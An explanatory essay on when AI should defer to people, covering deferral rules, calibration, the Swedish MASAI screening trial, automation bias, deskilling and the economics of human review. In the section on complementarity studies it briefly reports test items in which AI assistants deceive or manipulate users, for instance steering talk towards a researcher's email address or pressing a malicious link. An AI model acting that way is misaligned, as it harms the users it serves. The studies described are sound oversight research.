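Suppose an insurer loses an average of $1,000 for each wrong decision on a claim, and a claims handler's time costs $50 per claim. Sending a claim to the handler saves money only if the handler is more than 5 percentage points less likely than the AI to make a mistake (50 ÷ 1,000).

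| Claim | AI's chance of error | Handler's chance of error | Expected cost if the AI decides | Expected cost if the handler decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegible receipt | 45% | 50% | $450 | $550 |
| Customer with a complicated history | 20% | 5% | $200 | $100 |
| Cracked windscreen | 3% | 1% | $30 | $60 |

The AI is least certain about the illegible receipt, but the handler can't read it either. Only the claim from the customer with the complicated history should go to the handler. The total expected cost is then $580, compared with $680 if the AI decided all three claims.

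To use Chow's rule, the insurer might set the fixed cost at the handler's average, about $237. The AI would then pass only the illegible receipt to the handler, and the total would rise to $780. Deferring by confidence alone would therefore be worse here than full automation, even though the handler is better than the AI at two of the three claims. The insurer would probably do best to ask the customer for a clearer copy of the receipt, an option neither rule includes.

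The cost of the handler's time depends on what else the handler could be doing, so it isn't fixed at $50. When claims pile up, each one the handler takes delays the others, so the AI should keep more of them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this problem for a language model that passes questions to experts who have a queue.

### Learning the rule from examples

The insurer can't look up the two chances of error, so it has to estimate them for every new claim. Madras and colleagues trained a model to either answer or pass the case to a person, an approach they called learning to defer. They scored each pass by how well the person then did, whereas the older approach gave every pass the same fixed penalty. They proved that their method reduces to the older one if the person does equally well on every case.

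*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) treats deferral as one more answer the model can give. A model that sorts scans into "cancer" and "no cancer" gets a third option, "ask the doctor". Each training example must contain a scan, the true diagnosis and the doctor's diagnosis. Training raises the model's score for the true diagnosis and, whenever the doctor was right, also raises the score for "ask the doctor".

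With enough examples and a flexible enough model, the scores become proportional to the chance that each diagnosis is true and the chance that the doctor is right. Suppose a scan has a 60% chance of showing cancer, and doctors get scans like it right 80% of the time. The weights for "cancer", "no cancer" and "ask the doctor" are then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, or 33%, 22% and 44% of the total. "Ask the doctor" scores highest, so the scan goes to the doctor. If doctors got such scans right only 55% of the time, the AI would make the diagnosis itself, even though it would be no more certain of the answer. The method can also count the doctor's time against asking.

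Training the diagnosis and the deferral rule together also helps when the model is small or examples are few, because training can focus on the cases that doctors get wrong and leave the others to them. On artificial data, joint training scored 6.4 points higher on average than a method that estimated the AI's and the expert's confidence separately. The gain was smaller on photographs labelled by real people, where the system got 96.3% right, compared with 95.1% for the separate estimates and 95.2% for a simulated person who made the same kinds of mistakes as the labellers. The AI handled about half the photographs.

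Most of the experts in these experiments were computer simulations with fixed strengths. Real data are harder to get because ordinary records seldom contain both a doctor's independent opinion and the correct diagnosis. For example, a woman whose scan looks healthy usually doesn't have a biopsy to confirm it. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) proposes reducing this problem by choosing the cases most worth showing to people.

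### When the person, the model or the cases change

A learned rule fits the person, the model and the cases that produced its training data, but a person's performance can change within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. A rule based on the early figure would send them too many cases by late morning.

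Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks whether a person's recent answers were right and adjusts which cases it sends them. It beat the usual method in tests with simulated people whose accuracy drifted. In real use, though, such a system receives the person's answers only on the cases it sends them. If it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it stops receiving the answers that could show she has recovered.

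The rule can itself make people less accurate. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) applied three deferral methods to chest X-rays. The methods sent people about a tenth of all X-rays, but between 38% and 48% of those in the rare class, which made up only 3% of the training images. The researchers then had 226 people sort deferred pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. People who received mostly one kind were less accurate on that kind than people who received a more even mix. The most likely explanation is that they expected a mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. An estimate of human accuracy based on an ordinary mix of cases may therefore be too high for the cases a rule sends to people.

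Replacing the model causes a different problem, because the new version may correctly handle many of the cases that the old rule sends to people and make mistakes on others that the rule leaves with the AI. Given how much models improved during 2026, a rule fitted in the spring could be sending people the wrong cases by autumn. When new kinds of cases arrive, the AI's answers and the estimate of its errors can fail together, since both are based on the same past examples.

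### Calibration and confident errors

Calibration is the match between how confident a person or model is and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are right. Chow's rule assumes good calibration. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), earlier work by Fumera and others showed that the rule performs badly when the probabilities are far off.

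Engineers can often fix poor calibration by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy on cases with known answers. If its answers at 95% confidence are right 80% of the time, they treat 95% confidence as 80% from then on.

Deferral also needs discrimination, meaning that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, and this correction doesn't help with that. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no basis for choosing which cases to send to a person. Discrimination is usually measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence doesn't help separate the two and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

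Good calibration and discrimination on past cases don't guarantee either on novel ones. Suppose a model uses the width of a shadow on an X-ray to estimate the odds that it is a tumour. Trained on shadows of 2 to 8 mm, the model gives even odds at 5 mm and doubles them with each extra millimetre. At 8 mm it gives odds of 8 to 1, or 89%, which may be accurate. Then a patient leaves on a coat with a 15 mm button, and the model gives odds of 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%, that the button is a tumour. It gives its highest probability to the shadow least like its training examples. It also has no category for buttons, so it has to divide 100% between "tumour" and "no tumour".

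Real models use far more than one measurement, but they can extrapolate in the same way. A rule based on confidence would leave the button with the AI, just as a Waymo car that mistakes a closed road for an open one doesn't ask a remote worker for help. A separate check for unusual inputs could flag the button because of its size. A hospital can also send doctors a small random sample of the cases the AI would otherwise keep. This check is cruder, but it can reveal kinds of error nobody anticipated, and it keeps estimates of the doctors' and the AI's accuracy up to date.

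### A gain of 0.4 points

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested deferral by confidence on a language model. They collected 1,886 items from nine sources, including graduate-level science questions, questions about long stories, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer and the average confidence it reported for that answer. At least three people from a pool of 420 online participants also answered each item and rated their confidence.

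The researchers left 300 items out of the routing test because the AI got 98% of them right. They used 40% of the rest to calibrate the AI's and the people's confidence and to choose thresholds, then tested several rules on the remaining 952 items. The simplest rule sent an item to people when the AI's confidence was below a threshold. Other rules also used the people's confidence.

The AI alone got 68.9% of items right, and the people's majority answer got 49.9%. The AI was wrong and the people were right on 8.9% of items (the complementarity region), so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have scored about 78%. The best rules scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points more than the AI alone, or about four items out of 952. The study was too small to distinguish such a gain from chance.

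The rules left between 93% and 99% of items with the AI. Because people did so much worse on average, choosing their answer required strong evidence, which the AI's confidence didn't provide. On the items about deception, the discrimination measure was about 0.5, which is no better than chance, and better calibration can't fix that.

The mistakes did follow a pattern, but confidence didn't reflect it. In one set of conversations, people caught assistants that manipulated users socially, for instance by steering the talk towards a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links. Choosing cases for human review by content rather than confidence might therefore work better.

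Xu and colleagues also tried to make the people more accurate on the items where the AI was least confident. They showed participants the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy on 122 test items rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions.

| Low-confidence items | People unaided | People shown two AI answers |
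|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The rise on items the AI got wrong could easily be due to chance, and a team can beat the AI only on those items. Routing with these better-informed people again reached 69.3% over all 952 items.

In another arrangement, the AI split each item into smaller questions and asked people only about those where its confidence was below 80%. This raised people's majority score on fact-finding questions from 45% to 55%, but the answers to all 17 deception items were wrong. The AI split one conversation, in which an assistant was trying to get a user to click a malicious link, into ten questions about gardening, none of which was about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

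The participants weren't experts, which matters a great deal for graduate-level science, and GPT-5-mini was a small model even when it was new. But a follow-up with other models and more evenly matched people had the same difficulty. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 items related to overseeing AI. The majority answer of three people was right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The people alone were right on 12.7% of items, and Sonnet alone on 15.5%.

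As with the doctor reading scans, deferral beats the AI alone only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. Sending items to people at random would fail this test, because the share corrected (12.7%) would be smaller than the share spoiled (15.5%). Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, model, confidence measure and form of assistance. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average was 0.3 points below that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Their rule based on content found more of the AI's mistakes than one based on how consistently the model answered, but it also overrode more correct answers.

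The people would still have been a more useful partner for a model here than a second AI. A perfect rule for choosing between people and one model would have scored 78 to 79%, compared with 75% for choosing between Sonnet and Gemini. In the Polish consultations, by contrast, other AI systems caught nearly all the mistakes that doctors could have caught.

### One radiologist or two

Deferral has worked much better in Swedish breast screening. Under the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk mammograms.

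Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to this procedure and 52,872 to the standard one (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). Earlier results showed a 44% reduction in reading work and a 29% increase in cancers found (ICT&health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026). If the standard procedure takes 200 readings per 100 women, a 44% cut leaves 112, so about 12 women in 100 would have had a second reader.

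Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more cancers isn't necessarily good. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

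ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction. But the rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 (the square root of 82 + 93). The trial was designed to test whether the AI procedure was acceptably close to the standard one, and it passed that test. It didn't establish that the AI procedure leads to fewer interval cancers.

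The evidence of improvement is stronger for sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening finds. The medical reference service epocrates reports that sensitivity was 73.8% with two radiologists and significantly higher with AI. The 29% increase in detection implies a sensitivity of about 80% with AI. Both procedures cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the extra detection didn't come from recalling more healthy women.

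### Why the Swedish rule worked

Routing a case wrongly did less harm in MASAI than in the two routing studies. If the AI gave a woman with cancer a low score, a radiologist still read her mammogram and could recall her. In the other studies, the AI's answer was final for any item that a rule left with it.

There was also more work to save, because fewer than 1 in 100 women had cancer and on most examinations the second reader could only confirm that nothing was wrong. The AI only had to identify cases where a second opinion was unlikely to matter, not those where a radiologist would do better than it. By contrast, GPT-5-mini was wrong on almost a third of the test items, and people could correct fewer than a third of those mistakes.

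The AI's score was probably more informative as well, because it came from a system built for one task, reading images of the same kind from a stable screening programme. GPT-5-mini had to report its confidence on tasks as different as chemistry and spotting sabotage. Radiologists also train for years to read mammograms, while most online participants had presumably never studied graduate-level chemistry.

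The studies also used different standards of success. MASAI compared its procedure with two radiologists and had no group screened by AI alone, so its results don't show whether the radiologists added a great deal to the AI or very little. Xu and colleagues' routing would look excellent if it were compared only with people working without AI, because it scored 19 points more than they did.

The trial also can't separate the effect of the routing from the effect of the scores and marks the radiologists saw. Removing a second reader is unlikely to increase detection by itself, so the gain probably came from how the radiologists used the scores and marks. This makes the remaining reader more important, because on nearly nine in ten examinations nobody else would notice if that radiologist wrongly accepted a low score.

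## Why people often fail to correct AI

Like the Swedish screening programme, many organisations plan to rely on people to notice when the AI is wrong. The AI does most of the work, and people also handle the novel and ambiguous cases. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such plans tend to undermine themselves.

### Hard cases without practice

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers had automated whatever they knew how to automate. This left the operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

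Taking over requires skills that operators no longer practise. An experienced operator moves a plant's output to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades as well, because people recall best what they use often. Yet operators take over only when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the plants of her day relied on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later operators wouldn't have had that training.

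Watching is no easier, as Fitts and colleagues had suspected in 1951. Laboratory studies had shown that even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Having operators log the readings doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. If a firm installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for judging those decisions.

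The same could happen to an insurer whose AI settles 99 claims in 100 and passes the hardest one to a handler. A handler who has spent ten years on ordinary claims can spot a strange repair bill because they know what a normal one looks like. Their successor may not learn this, having seen mostly strange ones.

Bainbridge's argument is weaker for office work in one respect, because a claim can usually wait until the handler has read the file. Plant operators sometimes have only seconds to react, though those who ran a plant manually used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for its current state. She noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience. A handler with 30 hard claims a day will likewise stay in practice, at least at hard claims, but one with two a month won't. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need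 a person, may need the largest investment in training.

### Following wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a well-known experiment on overreliance. In it, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

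| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Implied score on all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column combines the two results, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%, and only the most experienced group did about as well. All three groups also rejected nearly one in five correct suggestions.

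These figures don't predict what happens in a clinic. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI, and 30% of them were wrong, far more than with systems in clinical use. The right and wrong suggestions also concerned different mammograms, so harder images may explain part of the gap.

A 2026 eye-tracking study, *Augmentation or erosion?*, avoids that last problem because ten British screening readers read the same 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They apparently took the lack of a mark as a sign that the image was clear. A Swedish radiologist who reads a mammogram alone has to avoid the same mistake. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. In the Swedish trial, the AI also helped radiologists see cancers, and they found more overall.

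Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI marked harmless features as aneurysms, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable either way. Each figure comes from only 30 ratings, but if the pattern holds, experience is the best protection against wrong advice, and automation may prevent the next generation from getting that experience.

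People also follow wrong advice from other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment, in which incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Better AI and less attention

A more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, but people may check its work less carefully. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2022 field experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed job applications with AI help. Recruiters with the better AI read the applications less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one.

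As a hypothetical example, suppose one AI is wrong in 20% of cases, and the recruiter, who has learned to distrust it, catches 60% of its mistakes. That leaves errors in 8% of cases. A second AI is wrong in only 10% of cases, but the recruiter has mostly stopped checking and catches only 10% of its mistakes. That leaves errors in 9% of cases, so the team with the better AI does slightly worse. An AI that was wrong in 2% of cases would do better than either team even if nobody checked it. The problem therefore mainly concerns systems that are good enough for people to relax their checking but not good enough to use unchecked.

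People can also misjudge where an AI's ability ends. In a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and others, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it on work the AI could do. On a task just beyond its ability, they were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly. Current models could probably do that task, but every model has limits. Consultants who have just watched an AI succeed at several similar-looking tasks have little reason to suspect that it will fail at the next one.

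All of these systems except the one in the eye-tracking study date from 2023 or earlier. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a trial published in 2026, tested doctors' reliance on a language model. The 44 doctors worked through six written cases and could consult the model's suggestions. For half of them, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others, although all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Because the errors were planted, the result is little evidence of how often a current model makes them, but it suggests that doctors remain vulnerable to a model's errors.

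### Rejecting good advice

People also rely too little on AI, which makes overreliance harder to fix. Agarwal and others found in 2023 that giving radiologists an AI's predictions didn't improve their average performance. Margondai and colleagues report that this was because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading.

Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not before any evidence is considered. The radiologist's reading favours disease by 3 to 1, and the AI's prediction, based on other evidence, favours no disease by 9 to 1. The combined odds of disease are 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. If the radiologist gives the AI's prediction half the weight it deserves, they treat 9 to 1 as 3 to 1 (the square root, because evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale) and arrive at a 50% chance, which could lead them to order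 an unnecessary biopsy.

Now suppose the radiologist and the AI both favour disease by 4 to 1, but only because both have reacted to the same shadow. The AI's prediction adds nothing, and the chance of disease is still 80%. A radiologist who treats the two judgements as independent multiplies the odds and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. Even giving the AI's prediction half weight produces odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. The same radiologist can therefore be too slow to change their mind when the AI disagrees and too confident when it agrees. Telling them to trust the AI more would help with the first problem but worsen the second.

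Something like underreliance may also occur in ordinary practice. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. With an AI that marks possible polyps, less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of examinations, up from 31.9% without it. Experienced doctors found one in 26.7% with the AI and 28.3% without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the experienced doctors may have been averse to the software, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. They didn't test this explanation, and the AI may simply have had less to add to an experienced doctor's search.

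### Colonoscopy after the AI arrived

The most discussed evidence that people lose skill after they start using AI comes from four Polish centres. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after, when the date determined whether AI was used. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of the 648 done without AI afterwards.

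The study didn't randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so something other than the AI may have changed. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers detection, but more of them were men, which raises it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

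Increased workload is a stronger rival explanation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani noted that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The second figure leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, so the true total was higher. Tired or hurried doctors would find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months.

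Critics also object that other measures didn't fall significantly. But the average number of adenomas per examination fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, nearly the same proportion as the detection rate. The study couldn't rule out chance because this number varies so much between patients. Detection of advanced adenomas didn't change, so if the decline was real, it seems to have affected the less serious growths.

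The two later studies found no lasting loss. Pedersen and colleagues measured the Norwegian doctors again after removing the AI. The experienced doctors found polyps in 27.2% of examinations, compared with 28.3% before they had used it, and the margin of error rules out a fall as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors, who were still using AI on other days, had a habit that would disappear once they stopped using AI. A doctor used to seeing marks on the screen might wait for them, and one laboratory study found that people's eyes move less across the image when AI is on.

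*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) is harder to reconcile with that idea. One Japanese centre had AI in half its examination rooms for three years, so doctors presumably moved between working with and without it, as they did in Poland. Detection without AI didn't decline, but doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, hiding a small loss. Together, the studies make a permanent loss of skill from a few months of AI use unlikely, while a short-term change of habit remains possible. In a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues described it as meant to generate hypotheses.

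If the habit is real, it also affects how to interpret trials of the AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points over examinations without it. If using AI had lowered the same doctors' unaided detection by 6 points, only about 2 points would be an improvement on their detection rate before they used AI. Zhou cautions that confirming this would require checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI at all.

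### Skills that people never acquire

Bainbridge's concern about the next generation is about learning, which researchers have studied in randomised experiments. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, some of them with an AI assistant that would give the solution if they typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had been given the assistant did worse on these and gave up more easily than those who had worked alone.

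*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports an average loss of about 0.42 standard deviations across trials with 1,222 people. The loss was mostly among those who asked for solutions rather than hints. It also describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and didn't finish significantly faster.

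A proctored experiment by Contractor and Reyes had the opposite result. Access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had the AI explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains. Participants chose how to use the AI, so more capable learners may have chosen explanations. But the pattern is similar across these studies, which suggests that the effect on skill depends heavily on whether the person still does the thinking.

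Using AI can affect how well people check claims. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people spent several weeks judging whether claims were true. They did better while the AI was helping, but their accuracy on new claims right after using it declined from week to week.

### Remedies and their measured effects

The best-supported way to reduce overreliance is to have people form their own view before they see the AI's. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that this works, though people like the tool less. But less overreliance doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who gave their opinion first did no better than those who saw the AI's first. Someone who has committed to an answer may defend it against good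 advice as well as bad. The method therefore suits work in which the person is often right when the AI is wrong, and may do harm where the AI is much stronger.

Showing more of the AI's reasoning has mixed results. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a finding that transparency can make people accept advice more often, whether or not it is correct. Margondai and colleagues found in research with 557 decision-makers that transparency helped people match their trust to the system's reliability, though some users felt they had less autonomy.

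Planted errors could keep people alert or test how alert they are. The closest thing to evidence for the first use is Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters, in which those given a deliberately imperfect AI did better. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which computer aid made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer too.

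The second use needs far fewer errors. Margondai and colleagues propose planting known mistakes and counting how many the reviewers catch. A firm can't calculate the share caught from ordinary records because nobody knows how many real mistakes slipped through. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted mistakes has a measured rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%, so the test has to run for some time or cover a whole team to narrow that range. The test covers only the kinds of mistakes somebody has thought of, and the firm has to remove any planted mistake a reviewer misses before it affects a real customer or patient.

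Training on an AI's typical mistakes seems more promising than general courses, but there is little evidence for this. The planted errors misled doctors even though they had all taken the same 20-hour course. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm. Dratsch told the radiology society RSNA that showing the probability of each output, teaching users how a system reasons and making them feel accountable could all help, but his experiment didn't test any of these.

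Bainbridge suggested keeping operators in practice by letting them control the plant manually for a short time in each shift, or by giving them a simulator. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend something similar for doctors, with separate audits of their work with and without AI. They give no measured effect for either proposal. If AI caused the decline in the Polish study, regular practice alone didn't prevent it, even though 47% of the later examinations (648 of 1,382) took place without AI, far more practice than any such scheme would offer.

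Which skills people practise may matter more than how often they practise. Research on airline pilots, summarised by Margondai and colleagues, found that automation left manual flying skills largely intact but weakened pilots' ability to track the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. By analogy, a claims handler should practise working out what is wrong with a claim as well as filling in the form without help.

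Ways to protect learners' skills have been tested somewhat better. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports that a mathematics tutor designed to guide pupils largely removed the harm that unrestricted AI did to their later unaided work. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback that made them reflect on how they were using an assistant relied on it for fewer answers and later scored close to people who had never had AI. Both designs mostly prevented a loss, but neither made people better than they would have been without AI.

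### Rules that require a person

Many laws and policies nevertheless rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green examined 41 such government policies in 2022 and concluded that people largely can't provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that the policies can do harm by making flawed systems look legitimate and creating a false sense of security. An agency may adopt an unreliable algorithm that it would not let decide alone, because an official signs each decision.

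Some failures are also invisible to anyone who looks at one case at a time. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who received a false alert couldn't tell whether such errors were common. This supports Green's argument, since a study of the whole system exposed a problem that having another doctor approve each alert would not have.

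There is still a case for requiring human review. People in these experiments caught fewer mistakes than policymakers assume, but they did catch some, and Dratsch's most experienced radiologists gave the right rating in almost half the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. A required reviewer also gives the person affected someone to appeal to. Reviewers don't have to stay vigilant to handle an appeal, because it directs them to a particular decision and often supplies a fact the algorithm lacked. Also, if a firm could drop human review whenever its reviewers performed badly, it would have a reason to give them too little time.

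These arguments support requiring that human review be effective, not just that it take place. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that someone can satisfy a "human in the loop" requirement by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. Margondai and colleagues want regulators to set standards for the person and machine together, such as the share of errors they catch, and to require proof that people have kept their skills. Reviewers' override rate is easier to measure but hard to interpret, because a rate near zero could mean that they have stopped checking or that the AI is nearly always right. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for most medical devices.

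## The choice between full automation and teaming

A firm can choose to have a human reviewer even where no law requires one, and management writers have often recommended it. *Artificial Intelligence and Management* (Raisch and Krakowski, 2021) discusses three business books that advised organisations to prioritise close collaboration between people and machines over automation. This advice is hard to defend as a general rule, because a person's time always costs money but only sometimes improves the result.

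### What each arrangement costs

Suppose a freight company must file a customs declaration for each shipment. An AI can prepare one for $1 and gets 5% of them wrong. If an employee spends ten minutes checking the AI's work, the cost rises to $11 and the error rate falls to 3%. An employee working without AI takes an hour, which costs $60, and gets 1% wrong. These figures are invented, but a firm can measure its own.

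The expected cost of a declaration is its running cost plus the error rate multiplied by the loss per error.

| Loss per error | AI alone | AI with review | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $6 | $14 | $61 |
| $1,000 | $51 | $41 | $70 |
| $10,000 | $501 | $311 | $160 |

Review costs $10 more per declaration than AI alone and prevents 2 errors in 100 declarations, which is $500 per error prevented (10 ÷ 0.02). Having the employee do all the work costs another $49 per declaration and prevents 2 more errors in 100, which is $2,450 per error prevented (49 ÷ 0.02). Full automation is therefore cheapest when an error costs less than $500, AI with review when it costs between $500 and $2,450, and the employee alone when it costs more than $2,450.

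These bands move a long way when the error rates change.

| Situation | AI alone cheapest | AI with review cheapest | Person alone cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | Under $500 | $500 to $2,450 | Over $2,450 |
| Better AI: 2% errors, 1.2% after review | Under $1,250 | $1,250 to $24,500 | Over $24,500 |
| Review catches nothing | Under $1,475 | Never | Over $1,475 |
| Novel goods: AI 20% errors, 12% after review, person 2% | Under $125 | $125 to $490 | Over $490 |

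A better AI makes full automation the cheapest option over a wider range of losses. It weakens the case for a person working alone even more, because that person is currently only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the AI with review. If the AI's error rate fell to 1%, the person alone would never be the cheapest option, however large the loss, while review would still be worth its cost for losses above $2,500. This assumes that the employee still catches two in five of the AI's mistakes, although people may check a better AI less carefully.

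If the employee catches nothing, review adds $10 to the cost of each declaration without preventing any errors. Suppose the company doesn't know this and an error costs $2,000. It expects to pay $71 per declaration with review, so it chooses review over having an employee prepare the declaration from scratch for $80. The true cost with review is $111.

Every threshold is lower for novel goods, such as a type of product newer than the AI's training data. At $1,000 per error, an employee should review the AI's declarations for ordinary goods but prepare declarations for novel goods without the AI, which cuts the expected cost of a novel shipment from $131 to $80. If novel goods make up a tenth of shipments, the AI's average error rate is 6.5%, and a company that looked only at this average would choose review for everything. To do better, it needs a deferral rule that recognises novel goods.

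### Costs outside the model

The loss per error is an average, and rare disasters can account for most of it. Suppose one in 100,000 of the AI's declarations leads to a $10 million loss that an employee would have prevented. That adds $100 to the expected cost of every automated declaration. A trial of 10,000 declarations has about a 90% chance of containing no such case, so the company would probably leave the $100 out of its calculation. A flaw in the software can also cause the same error in thousands of shipments before anyone notices.

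Automation is easier to justify when mistakes can be reversed. If the company holds each declaration for an hour and withdraws any that prove wrong, the average loss might fall from $1,000 to $300. Full automation would then be cheapest, and the delay might cost less than the reviewers.

Review can also cause delays, since work that takes an employee ten minutes to check may wait two days in a queue. If each day of delay costs $20, the wait raises the added cost of review over AI alone from $10 to $50, and review pays only when an error costs more than $2,500.

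The company may also count only its own losses. If a mistake costs the company $300 and its customer $4,000, full automation is cheapest for the company, but a person working alone would be cheapest for both combined. Liability law can correct this by making the company pay for the customer's loss. It can also distort the choice if a reviewer's signature shifts the blame to an employee without reducing errors.

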